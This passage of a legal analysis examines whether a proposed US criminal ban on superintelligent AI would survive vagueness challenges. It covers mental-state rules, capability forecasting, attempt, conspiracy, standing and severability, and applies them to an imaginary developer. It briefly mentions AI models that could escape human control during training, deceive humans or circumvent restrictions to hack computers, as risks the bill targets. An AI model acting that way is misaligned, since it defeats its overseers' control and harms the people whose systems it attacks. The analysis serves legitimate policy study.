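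Congress could fix this by making the department's published line the only definition that prosecutors may use. But a truly superintelligent model below the line would then be legal until the department acted. Congress could limit that risk by letting the department order a developer to stop work immediately and making it a crime to disobey.

The department would also need time to write its rules. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite agency estimates that range from six months to more than four years for a single rule, with an average of three and a half years at the Food and Drug Administration. Congress can authorize an agency to issue a rule first and take comments afterward, and agencies can sometimes skip the comment period in a national security emergency. These shortcuts would also shorten the bill's pause on advanced AI. The superintelligence ban would need its own temporary statutory threshold,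 like the one in SB 1047, or developers would have only the general definition to go by until the department published a better one.

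## Knowledge requirements and capabilities that cannot be predicted before training

Until an agency published a measurable threshold, prosecutions under the superintelligence ban would depend on the statute's general definition and on proof of the developer's state of mind. Courts have sometimes upheld unclear criminal laws because prosecutors had to prove that the defendant knew or intended what he was doing. Knowledge or intent is harder to prove in AI than in most fields, because developers usually learn what a model can do only after training it.

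### How proof of knowledge can rescue an unclear law

In 1943, Sheriff Mack Claude Screws of Baker County, Georgia, and two other officers arrested Robert Hall, a Black man accused of stealing a tire, and fatally beat him outside the courthouse. Federal prosecutors charged them under a law that punishes officials who "willfully" deprive someone of constitutional rights. The officers argued that the law was too vague because it covered every such right, including any that judges had not yet recognized.

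In *Screws v. United States* (1945), Justice William O. Douglas saved the law by reading "willfully" narrowly. An officer had to intend to take away a specific right that the Constitution's text or earlier rulings had already made definite, though he did not have to be thinking about the Constitution. Three dissenters objected that a law "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps," because requiring someone to act on purpose does not clarify which acts are forbidden. Douglas's reading mostly escapes this objection because it confines the crime to rights that were already defined. Judges could not easily confine a superintelligence ban in the same way, since no earlier rulings define superintelligence.

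In *Boyce Motor Lines*, the case of the truck that exploded in the Holland Tunnel, the knowledge requirement concerned a more concrete fact. The statute punished only those who "knowingly" broke the rule about avoiding tunnels, so prosecutors had to prove that a safer, commercially practicable route existed and that the company either knew of it and chose the tunnel anyway or willfully neglected to look for one.

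*Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007) is closer to AI training because the doctors could not fully control how a procedure would turn out. Congress had banned a method of abortion in which the doctor partly delivers a living fetus before killing it. The law used anatomical landmarks, such as the navel, to specify how far the delivery had to go, and the doctor had to intend from the outset to deliver that far. Doctors objected that a lawful procedure might pass a landmark by accident. Justice Anthony Kennedy answered that the doctor would then lack the required intent and would commit no crime. He added that the intent requirement limited prosecutors' discretion, so such a requirement can help prevent arbitrary enforcement as well as provide fair notice.

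An AI developer who crossed a published limit by accident could make the same defense. But Kennedy relied on the landmarks as well as on intent. The price law that the Court struck down in *Cohen Grocery* (1921) also punished only those who acted "willfully". The grocer meant to charge $10.07 for about 50 pounds of sugar, but he had no way to know whether a jury would think that price unreasonable, so the word "willfully" did not help him.

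### Knowing the facts and knowing the law

Criminal law usually requires a defendant to know the facts that make his conduct illegal, but not to know that a law forbids it. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found that Harold Staples's rifle could fire automatically, which made it an unregistered machine gun. He said it had never done so while he owned it. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew the rifle could fire automatically, but not that he knew the registration law. A developer whose model has an ability nobody has yet elicited is in much the same position as Staples.

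*Ruan v. United States* (2022) extended this protection to a much less definite fact. Two doctors were each sentenced to more than 20 years in prison for prescribing opioids and other drugs. Doctors may prescribe such drugs only for a "legitimate medical purpose" in the usual course of practice, and both said they believed they had done so. The statute covered acts done "knowingly or intentionally", but the parties disputed whether those words applied to the lack of authorization. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the Court that they did. Courts presume that Congress wants proof of a guilty mind for whatever separates wrongful from innocent conduct. Because prescribing drugs is a doctor's ordinary work, only the lack of authorization made it a crime.

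Training a model is likewise an AI company's ordinary work, and it would be criminal only because of the finished system's capability. Under *Ruan*, a court would therefore probably apply the Sanders-Casar bill's recklessness requirement to that capability as well as to the act of training.

What a developer would have to know is less clear under a law against "knowingly" building a system that "exceeds human cognitive performance". Prosecutors could argue that the developer only had to know the test results. In *Hamling v. United States* (1974), the Court held that someone who mails obscene material must know its character and contents, but need not know that the law counts it as obscene. On that approach, a developer who knew every score but sincerely believed its system fell short of human performance, because it compared the system with experts, could be convicted if the jury compared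 the system with ordinary adults.

The developer would cite *Ruan* and argue that it is guilty only if it knew the system exceeded humans in the sense Congress meant. This would protect honest developers, but it would make guilt depend on each developer's private reading of the statute. If two companies had identical models, the one whose engineers privately called theirs superintelligent would be easier to convict. Neither approach supplies the missing comparison. Justice Thomas made a similar point about "substantially similar" drugs in *McFadden*.

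### Crimes that turn on a prediction

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says that capabilities generally cannot be measured until after training, and that the most advanced models will likely have some abilities that remain unknown even then. A ban on creating superintelligent AI would therefore require developers to predict a model's capabilities before training it, and Supreme Court decisions conflict, or appear to, on whether the law may punish a wrong prediction.

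*Nash v. United States* (1913) is the leading case for the government. Turpentine traders accused of an antitrust conspiracy argued that nobody could know in advance how much restraint of trade was too much. Holmes rejected this, noting that an act causing death may be murder, manslaughter or an accident, depending on how dangerous it was "by common experience in the circumstances known to the actor". A driver who misjudges a risk can therefore be guilty even if he expected no harm.

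A year later, in *International Harvester Co. v. Kentucky* (1914), Holmes wrote the opinion striking down a Kentucky law that required a different kind of estimate. The law let companies combine unless they charged more or less than the "real value" of their goods, meaning the price in a fair market under normal conditions. A maker of farm machinery had to work out what farmers would have paid without the combination or anything else abnormal about the market. Holmes wrote that this demanded "gifts that mankind does not possess". He distinguished *Nash* as a case about actual conditions, in which precedent and familiar practice helped people stay within the law.

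A forecast of a model's test score resembles *Nash* in one way, because the model will exist and someone can check the forecast. No one could ever check Kentucky's imaginary price in *International Harvester*. But Holmes also relied on common experience, and developers have little experience with systems more capable than any built so far. The clause on disempowering humanity is closer to *International Harvester*, because it too depends on imagined events.

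In *Colautti v. Franklin*, the case on fetal viability, doctors disagreed about the odds of survival in particular cases and about what odds made a fetus "viable". Some refused to use a number at all. The Court called the Pennsylvania law, which punished honest mistakes, little more than "a trap for those who act in good faith", but left open whether a better drafted law would need proof of bad faith. AI developers could similarly disagree about how likely a training run is to produce a dangerous ability and about what likelihood is too high.

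### What developers can forecast

Developers are good at forecasting one number, the pretraining loss. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a text, and the loss measures how badly it does so on text it has not seen:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described predicting the model's final loss (lower is better) from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki 2026), proposed that developers compare models and set shared safety standards using perplexity, which is calculated directly from the loss.

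Because the loss is an average, it does not show which abilities have improved. Suppose 1 percent of the tokens in a test concern chemistry, and a new model gives each of them 2.7 times the probability that the old one did. The average loss falls by 0.01. It would fall by the same amount if the model had given every token a 1 percent higher probability, but the model would then have improved only slightly at chemistry.

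Reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, further weakens the link between loss and capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

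OpenAI's record also shows that the loss itself can change suddenly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis of 13 models, found that the loss on a fixed sample of the company's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. An outsider who extended the old trend in February would have expected a drop of less than 0.02 by November, while the new trend gives about 0.12. OpenAI's researchers knew what they had changed and may have expected the drop, which matters at trial because a mental state requirement concerns what the defendant knew.

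Two broad capability indexes do not show a matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a later METR note. METR suggested that models also differ in how well they use long answers to work through a problem, so the indexes can rise while the loss hardly moves. The earlier years fit that explanation, since Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more useful.

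Forecasts of particular abilities are less reliable. In 2025, Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data on whether small models' results on a task predict those of larger models, and found a predictable pattern in only 39 percent of cases. Small changes to the experiment could change the pattern completely. When OpenAI published its loss figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on the graph. His remark is too broad if it covers rough guesses, since anyone could have predicted that later models would write better code. But under a criminal limit, a developer has to know which side of the line a particular model will fall on.

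The developer can learn more about a model's capabilities during a training run by testing unfinished versions. These tests have limits, because a later round of reinforcement learning can add substantial capabilities, and some abilities may appear only when someone finds the right tools. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Still, a developer with a dozen sets of test results knows much more than it did on the first day, and Congress could define the crime to make use of that knowledge.

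### Four versions of the offense

Suppose Congress clearly defines the banned capability by prohibiting any model that scores 70 or more on a named test, with a fixed procedure for handling measurement error. The mental state requirement would still determine who commits the crime. The table leaves out any separate charge for attempt.

| Version of the crime | Model unexpectedly scores 75 and the lab deletes it at once | Lab aims for 75 but the model scores 60 | Model unexpectedly scores 75 and the lab keeps running it |
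|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for creating it | Guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Knowingly creating it | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Training with intent to create it | Not guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Continuing after a test or notice | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |

Strict liability would give developers the strongest reason to stay well below the limit. It would also punish a lab that reported an unexpectedly capable model and deleted it, which might discourage other labs from reporting. Courts accept strict liability mainly for regulatory offenses with light penalties, and in *Staples* a possible ten-year sentence was one reason the Court required proof of knowledge. A 20-year sentence for wrongly predicting a model's capabilities would be very hard to defend after *Colautti*, particularly if the limit was also unclear.

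A ban on *knowingly* creating the system would be much easier to defend in court but might apply to almost nobody. In criminal law, knowing that an act will have a result usually means being practically certain of it. A developer could be that certain when repeating a training run that had already produced a banned model, but rarely when training a new and more powerful one, which is the kind a ban is meant to prevent. The lab in the last column did not know the score when it created the model, so prosecutors would need a separate ban on possessing or running it.

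The recklessness standard in the Sanders-Casar bill would cover more of these risky training runs. If a lab forecasts a score of 62, with a 95 percent range from 50 to 74 and errors that follow a bell curve, the run has about a 10 percent chance of reaching 70. Jurors would have to decide whether that risk was substantial and whether the purpose of the run justified it. They make similar judgments about drivers and gun owners, so requiring them here would probably not make the law void for vagueness. But the bill's actual definition does not use a score, so the lab could not calculate this probability.

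A recklessness standard also gives a company some reason not to make forecasts, because a company cannot consciously disregard a risk it does not know about. Courts limit that tactic by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court defined deliberate ignorance as believing there is a high probability that a fact exists and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Failing to run an optional test would not, by itself, meet that definition. Congress could require tests at set points in every training run, so that a developer who skipped one would break a clear rule.

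A crime of training *with intent* to create a banned system avoids the forecasting problem, since a person knows his own purpose. Prosecutors usually struggle to prove purpose, but AI companies announce theirs to investors and put it in planning documents. An intent requirement would not cover a company that wanted only a better coding assistant and got something much more dangerous. That is a large omission for people who fear superintelligence because nobody can predict how it will arrive.

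Continuing after a test or an official notice comes closest to the choice in *Boyce*, because the developer has learned a specific fact and acts anyway. Congress would have to allow time for a safe shutdown. The Model Penal Code, a set of model laws that many states have followed, similarly gives someone who discovers that he possesses a forbidden thing time to get rid of it before his possession counts as an act.

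An official notice also needs to be based on a standard. In *City of Chicago v. Morales* (1999), a city ordinance let police arrest suspected gang members and their companions for loitering only if they had ignored an order to leave. The Supreme Court still struck the ordinance down, because the order came after the loitering and the law gave officers too much freedom to decide who was loitering. A stop notice that rested only on the AI department's opinion that a system was superintelligent would have the same fault.

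In practice, the test may come too late. A model able to escape human control might do so during training, before anyone had scored it, and a developer who had received no warning would have committed no crime under this version. *Legal Considerations* describes a rule that would apply earlier. American law stops companies from making a new chemical until they have cleared it with the Environmental Protection Agency. A chemical is new if it is not on the agency's list, so the company does not have to predict whether it is dangerous. Every newly trained AI model would be new in that sense, so a similar AI law would also need a size limit or some other way to exempt harmless models.

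### Attempt and conspiracy

The ban described in Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary would also punish attempts. The summary doesn't name a mental state for them, but courts would probably supply one. Federal courts generally require proof that the defendant intended to commit the crime and took a substantial step toward it. This intent requirement can be stricter than the one for the completed crime. The Supreme Court noted in *Braxton v. United States* (1991) that attempted murder requires an intent to kill, although murder does not. A developer who recklessly risked building superintelligence but failed to build it would therefore probably not be guilty of an attempt.

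An attempt charge would make the knowing-creation version much broader. The lab that aimed for 75 and reached 60 would be guilty, and prosecutors could act before a dangerous system existed. An unworkable plan would usually be no defense. Someone who buys powdered sugar believing it is cocaine can be guilty of attempted possession, and a startup with a hopeless design could likewise be guilty of attempting to build superintelligence if it had gone far enough with the work.

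The best answer to *Johnson* is that jurors can examine a real system, but that answer would not be available in these cases. In an attempt case, jurors would compare a planned system with the definition. That might be easy if the plan described a machine better than every human at everything, which would meet any reading of the ban. Altman's remark that OpenAI was aiming at superintelligence comes close to such a plan, though prosecutors would also have to tie it to a particular run. If the plan called for beating specialists at half of a list of tasks, jurors would have to judge an imagined system against an unstated standard, and a vagueness challenge would be stronger than after a completed run.

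The summary would also punish anyone who tries to "circumvent" the pause or the bans. A company that stopped training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations to stay below the pause's threshold would be obeying the rule, but a prosecutor might call that circumvention. Congress has dealt with similar avoidance in banking. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a separate law forbids people to split up their cash to evade the report. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler with $100,000 in cash had bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each from several banks. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew this was illegal, and Congress soon removed that requirement. The banking law specifies the forbidden method, and a superintelligence ban could do the same, for example by forbidding developers to split one run among several companies, instead of leaving jurors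 to decide what "circumvent" means.

A conspiracy charge would let prosecutors act even earlier. Under the general federal statute, which carries up to five years in prison, two people commit the crime when they agree to break a federal law and one of them does something to carry out the agreement, such as ordering chips. Each person must know the aim of the agreement and mean to further it, so an engineer who cleaned data without knowing what the model was for would not be guilty.

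Suppliers are a harder case. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Court rejected the conspiracy convictions of people who had sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers, but in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943) it upheld the conspiracy conviction of a company that had sold very large amounts of morphine to a small-town doctor. The Court stressed that morphine was a restricted drug, whereas anyone could buy sugar, and that the size of the orders should have made the seller suspicious. A cloud company that rented out chips for a banned training run would argue that it sold computing power to everyone. That argument would be much weaker if the customer had told the company what the run was meant to produce.

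## Who could challenge the ban, and what a court might save

A developer can raise a vagueness claim by suing before it faces charges, asking a judge to dismiss an indictment, or appealing a conviction. An early suit carries the least risk but gives the judge the fewest facts.

At any stage, the developer can argue that the law is invalid as written, for everyone (a facial challenge). It can also argue more narrowly that the law is invalid for its own conduct (an as-applied challenge).

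### Suing before a prosecution

People can challenge a criminal law in federal court without first breaking it, but they must face a credible threat of arrest or prosecution. The Supreme Court wrote in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), in a passage quoted by the free speech group FIRE, that a challenger need not wait to be arrested or prosecuted.

That case concerned an Ohio law against false statements in political campaigns. An anti-abortion group had accused Congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion when he voted for the Affordable Care Act. He complained to the state elections commission but withdrew the complaint after losing his seat. The group wanted to make the same accusation against others, and the justices unanimously let it sue. A challenger had to plan to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the law arguably forbids, and had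 to face a credible threat of enforcement. The group met this test by describing specific statements it intended to make and pointing to the earlier complaint, as SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* explains.

The threat does not have to be certain. Lederman (2014), in *Susan B. Anthony List, Clapper footnote 5*, argues that the Supreme Court applied the easier of two standards, a substantial threat of harm, because the group challenging the law could never have shown that harm was "certainly impending".

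An AI company could easily describe its plans, since it would have a budget and a training schedule. It would have more trouble showing that the Constitution arguably protects training a model. It would meet that requirement if a judge thought training was a form of speech. If not, the result might depend on where the company sued, because federal courts have disagreed about how much of a threat challengers must show when speech isn't involved.

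Two 1997 decisions about the federal assault weapons ban show the disagreement. In *Navegar v. United States*, the D.C. Circuit let two gun makers challenge the parts of the ban that named their products, because Congress had plainly singled them out. It did not let them challenge the parts that described guns by their features. In *National Rifle Association v. Magaw*, the Sixth Circuit was more generous to manufacturers and dealers, because complying with the ban disrupted their businesses. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, a developer could sue early over a ban that named its model but might have to wait to challenge a ban on "superintelligence".

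A new law also has no record of prosecutions that challengers could use to show a credible threat. According to Midpage's summary of *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, the threat of prosecution in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) was credible because the government had brought numerous prosecutions and would not rule out prosecuting the challengers. But in 1988 the Supreme Court let booksellers challenge a Virginia law before the state had enforced it, because nothing suggested that the state would leave it unenforced.

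A promise not to prosecute could defeat an early suit. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted calls for more federal oversight of AI, so his Justice Department might make such a promise if the ban passed during his term. A company would be unwise to rely on it, because prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges and the next attorney general could prosecute within that time.

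Even a successful suit might protect only the company that brought it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to block a government policy for people outside the case. Other developers could cite the first company's win, join a class action or rely on a trade association. An association can sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued alone.

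### After an indictment

A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the charges before trial. The judge assumes the facts in the indictment are true and decides whether the law is clear enough to punish the alleged conduct. This works well for a facial challenge, but an as-applied challenge often has to wait for evidence about what the model could do.

In *United States v. National Dairy Products* (1963), prosecutors charged a dairy company under a ban on "unreasonably low prices" meant to destroy competition. The trial judge dismissed the charges for vagueness, but the Supreme Court reinstated them because the indictment alleged that the company had sold milk below cost for that purpose. An indictment for building superintelligence could likewise describe a system that outperforms every specialist, and a judge might let that case go to trial even if the same law would be unclear when applied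 to a weaker system.

The government can appeal at once if the judge dismisses the case, but if the judge refuses, the defendant usually has to go through a trial and can appeal only after a conviction. A defendant who did not raise vagueness earlier faces a much harder test on appeal, as Justin Larson did in the drug analogue case. In *Class v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a guilty plea does not by itself prevent a defendant from arguing on appeal that the law is unconstitutional.

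### When a law is clear for the person challenging it

Captain Howard Levy, an Army doctor, refused to train Special Forces medics and urged Black soldiers to refuse to fight in Vietnam. A court-martial convicted him under military laws against conduct "unbecoming an officer and a gentleman" and conduct that harms "good order and discipline". In *Parker v. Levy* (1974), the Supreme Court held that someone whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot challenge it as vague because it is unclear for other people. Levy must have known that an officer could not urge soldiers to disobey orders. The Court also tolerated more vagueness because the laws governed the armed forces, so *Parker* is weaker support for a vague civilian law.

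In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court applied the same rule to a civilian law that forbids giving foreign terrorist groups "material support", including "training" and "expert advice or assistance". The plaintiffs wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a militant group, to use international law and petition the United Nations. *The Supreme Court, Material Support, and the Lasting Impact of Holder* explains that Chief Justice John Roberts considered only these planned activities. Teaching people to use international law was plainly "training", so it did not matter that the word might be unclear in other cases.

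The government also argued that the plaintiffs, who had consistently called their work "training", could hardly claim not to know what the word meant (Heins, 2012, *The Supreme Court and political speech in the 21st century*). AI companies describe their products in public too. In October 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI succeeded and then argued that "automate" was too vague, prosecutors would quote his statement to show that the company understood the word.

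#### Reconciling the rule with *Johnson*

In *Johnson*, the Court held that a few clear cases do not save a vague law, and it struck down the residual clause without deciding whether the clause clearly covered Johnson's own crime. Alito thought it did. If he was right, Johnson won even though the law clearly covered him, which is hard to reconcile with *Parker*.

Federal appeals courts have mostly kept both rules by separating what a challenger must prove from who may bring the challenge. In *United States v. Bramer* (2016), a man who admitted using drugs while owning guns challenged a law that bars an "unlawful user" of drugs from possessing guns. The Eighth Circuit accepted that after *Johnson* he did not have to show the law was vague in every case. But he still had to show it was vague in his own, and he had not. The Fourth Circuit rejected a similar challenge in *United States v. Hasson*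 (2022).

The Ninth Circuit reached much the same result for travelers on the government's No Fly List in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019). It treated *Johnson* and *Dimaya* as exceptions to the usual rule, which courts still cite in other settings. OpenJurist, a collection of court opinions, lists *Copeland*, the gravity knife case, among later decisions quoting the key sentence from *Humanitarian Law Project*.

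A developer would therefore want to show that the definition of superintelligence, like the residual clause, gives no reliable way to identify even the easy cases. That would be difficult, because a machine that beats every human at everything is an easy case. A court would probably first consider whether the definition covers the developer's own model, and if it clearly does, the court might never reach the facial challenge.

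A company that sues before being prosecuted has to show that the ban arguably covers its model, or it will lack standing, but also that the ban does not clearly cover the model, or its vagueness claim will fail. The best challenger would be a company that has a model near the boundary of the ban and is prominent enough to make prosecution likely.

### If the ban already covers today's models

The largest laboratories may not be in that position. Reason's November 19 article quotes the sponsors' claim that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". Both descriptions match precursor traits in the bill, and one trait is enough to make a system illegal. If the sponsors are right about the models and the traits, a leading developer would resemble the plaintiffs in *Humanitarian Law Project*, because the ban would clearly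 cover its conduct.

The argument is stronger for hacking than for research, because a tester can give a model a protected computer and see whether it breaks in, whereas the word "automate" is ambiguous. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. A company might cite that remark in favor of a narrow reading, but a press statement does not settle what a statute means. The company might also have to tell a judge that its models are less capable than its advertising suggests in order to avoid being clearly covered.

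If the company could not credibly do that, its real objection would be that the ban is too broad, since it outlaws useful products because of what later systems might do. Unless judges treated building or using the models as speech, the company would do better to ask Congress to amend the ban.

A company whose system clearly has the hacking trait could still challenge the words "exceeds human cognitive performance" as vague if prosecutors also accused it of building a system that meets that description. The practical benefit might be small, since a conviction under the hacking trait alone could carry a long sentence.

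### What a court can do short of striking the law down

Federal judges usually look for a way to save a statute before declaring it void. They can narrow its meaning, resolve an ambiguity in the defendant's favor, or remove one part and keep the rest.

#### Narrowing the definition to a core

In 2010, the Supreme Court heard the case of Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of the energy company Enron, who was serving a 24-year sentence. One charge rested on a law against schemes to deprive people of "the intangible right of honest services". In *Skilling v. United States*, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the Court that the phrase covered only bribes and kickbacks, the core of earlier honest-services cases. Prosecutors had not accused Skilling of taking either. Three justices objected that the majority was writing a new law instead of interpreting the old one.

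A judge could similarly limit the ban to systems that outperform the best human experts in most domains. This reading would give "human" a definite meaning. It would also narrow the crime, which is consistent with Gorsuch's statement in *Davis* that judges may not save a vague criminal law by broadening it. A federal judge would have more freedom to interpret a federal ban than the federal courts had in *Jane L.*, the Utah case about fetal experiments, because federal courts can authoritatively interpret federal laws but not state laws.

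The comparison with *Skilling* has a major weakness, though, because Ginsburg found the law's core in decades of court decisions, and no court has yet decided a superintelligence case. To adopt the researchers' stricter usage, a court would also have to replace "most", which Congress chose. That is harder to justify than interpreting "human", which Congress left open. Some current justices also distrust this method. In *Percoco v. United States* (2023), Gorsuch and Thomas wrote that the honest-services law was still too vague even after *Skilling*.

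#### The rule of lenity

Under the rule of lenity, a court that cannot settle the meaning of a criminal law adopts the reading that favors the defendant. Supreme Court justices disagree about how much doubt the rule requires. Some decisions require a "grievous ambiguity" that remains after a judge has tried every other method of interpretation. In *Wooden v. United States* (2022), Gorsuch argued for applying the rule whenever reasonable doubt remains, while Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought it should rarely matter.

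Lenity works when one reading is always narrower than another. A system that beats the best chemist also beats the average adult at chemistry, so reading the ban to mean "the best human" always favors the developer. Lists of domains can't be ranked this way. Suppose one model beats specialists in six of the ten domains on one list but only four of the ten on another, while a rival model does the reverse. Choosing either list would acquit one developer and convict the other. A judge could require a majority on every reasonable list, but would then have to decide which lists were reasonable.

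#### Keeping the parts that work

If a court finds part of a law invalid, it normally severs that part and keeps the rest, provided that the rest can operate alone and Congress would have wanted it to. In *Johnson*, for example, the Supreme Court struck down the residual clause but kept the listed crimes, such as burglary and arson. Utah's legislature had written that it would have passed each part of its abortion law separately, and in its 1996 reversal in the *Jane L.* litigation, the Supreme Court held that the appeals court should have accepted that statement. Congress could put a similar clause in the ban.

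Stan describes the bill's two definitions of superintelligence as alternatives, so a court could strike either one without changing the other. If the law required a system to meet both, striking one would make more systems illegal, and judges would be very reluctant to expand a crime that way. The definition based on human performance could stand alone if a judge read "human" narrowly. The definition based on destruction or disempowerment could stand alone grammatically, but it would probably need more rewriting than a court would do. If the final law kept the clause on easy modification from Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, a court could strike that clause and the ban would still cover systems that already have the forbidden abilities.

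The precursor ban is harder to divide. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence would have nothing to refer to if a court struck down both alternatives in the definition of superintelligence. Some of the six listed traits could survive if a judge treated them as a complete list. Hacking into computers and helping to design weapons are the best candidates because testers can check for both under controlled conditions, though the law would still need to set the required level of success. The ability to "deceive humans" is much vaguer.

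The pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations does not depend on the definition of superintelligence, so it could survive without the permanent ban, as could the new department and its approval rules. A court could strike down the ban and leave developers under a licensing system. That would be an odd result for a bill named after the ban, but easy to justify legally.

### One model under four laws

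Alder, an imaginary company, has trained a model using 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. The first stage alone took 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The model scores 68 percent on a test whose legal threshold is 70 percent. It beats ordinary adults in most subjects but specialists in only a few. The results in the table are predictions, since no court has ruled on any of these laws.

| Version of the crime | Alder's best vagueness argument | The government's answer | Likely result |
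|---|---|---|---|
| Recklessly building a system that exceeds humans in most domains | The law does not identify the humans or the domains | Jurors can examine a real model, and a judge can read "human" narrowly | Alder wins |
| Knowingly training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP | "Training" may mean only the first stage | Reinforcement learning is training, and either count gives a definite total | The challenge fails |
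| Knowingly building a model that scores 70 percent or more under a fixed procedure | The margin of error around 68 includes 70 | The law uses the official score, not the model's long-run rate | Alder has committed no crime |
| Knowingly running a model after an agency orders its developer to stop | The agency's reasons for the order were unclear | The order named the model and gave a date | The challenge fails |

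The government's best defense of the capability words is to read "human" as meaning the best specialists, but it would then lose this case, because Alder's model falls well short of that level. If "human" instead means ordinary adults, Alder can argue that nothing in the law warned it to use that comparison. A judge would probably rule for Alder without deciding the facial challenge. It is harder to predict whether the judge would do so by reading the law narrowly or by finding it vague as applied to Alder.

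The compute law is more dangerous for Alder, although Alder's total is only 2 percent over the limit. A judge who applied lenity might count only the first stage and acquit. But in *Chapman*, the LSD case, the Supreme Court found no grievous ambiguity in a similar dispute over what to include in the drug's weight. Alder would have a better chance of persuading jurors that it honestly miscounted.

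Alder's score is safe only if the testing procedure is complete. If the law set no limit on the number of tests and prosecutors kept testing the model until it reached 70, Alder could bring a strong as-applied challenge, much as Joseph Cracco did over his knife.

The agency order gives Alder the clearest notice, particularly if the agency had already published the standard behind it, so Alder's better argument would be that the agency made a mistake. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Supreme Court let an Idaho couple challenge an environmental order before the agency enforced it. Alder should do the same, because it may lose the chance later. In *Yakus*, the wartime beef case, sellers who had not disputed the price limits in a special court could not dispute them at their criminal trial, and Congress could set up the AI law the same way. An order without any published standard would be weaker,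 as *Morales* suggests.

#### A small team with a downloaded model

Now suppose Alder releases the model openly, and three engineers download it. They use another 10^21 FLOP to improve it, which costs about $1,100 if they rent chips at $2 an hour each. The new version scores 72 percent.

The team would have the same vagueness argument as Alder against the capability words, and jurors might find it harder to believe that three engineers had knowingly taken a serious risk of building superintelligence. The team would probably win if charged, but it might be unable to sue in advance because prosecutors would have little reason to threaten it.

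The compute law would probably not cover the team unless it counted Alder's original training, because the engineers themselves used only a ten-thousandth of the limit. If the law did count the original training but Alder had never published the total, the team's best defense would be that it did not know the model was over the limit. A vagueness challenge would fail, because the law would be clear even though the total was unknown to the team.

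The benchmark law would plainly cover the new version at 72 percent. The team might be innocent until it ran the test, but it could not keep the model afterwards if the law also banned possession. If the law included models that someone can "easily" modify to reach 70 percent, prosecutors could also use the $1,100 as evidence that Alder's original model was illegal.

The agency order was addressed to Alder, so the engineers would have no notice unless the agency published it and extended it to copies and modified versions of Alder's model. The agency would then have to specify how much of that model a new one could contain without being covered. Otherwise, the engineers could rely on *Springfield Armory*, in which the Sixth Circuit struck down as vague a ban on guns with "slight modifications".
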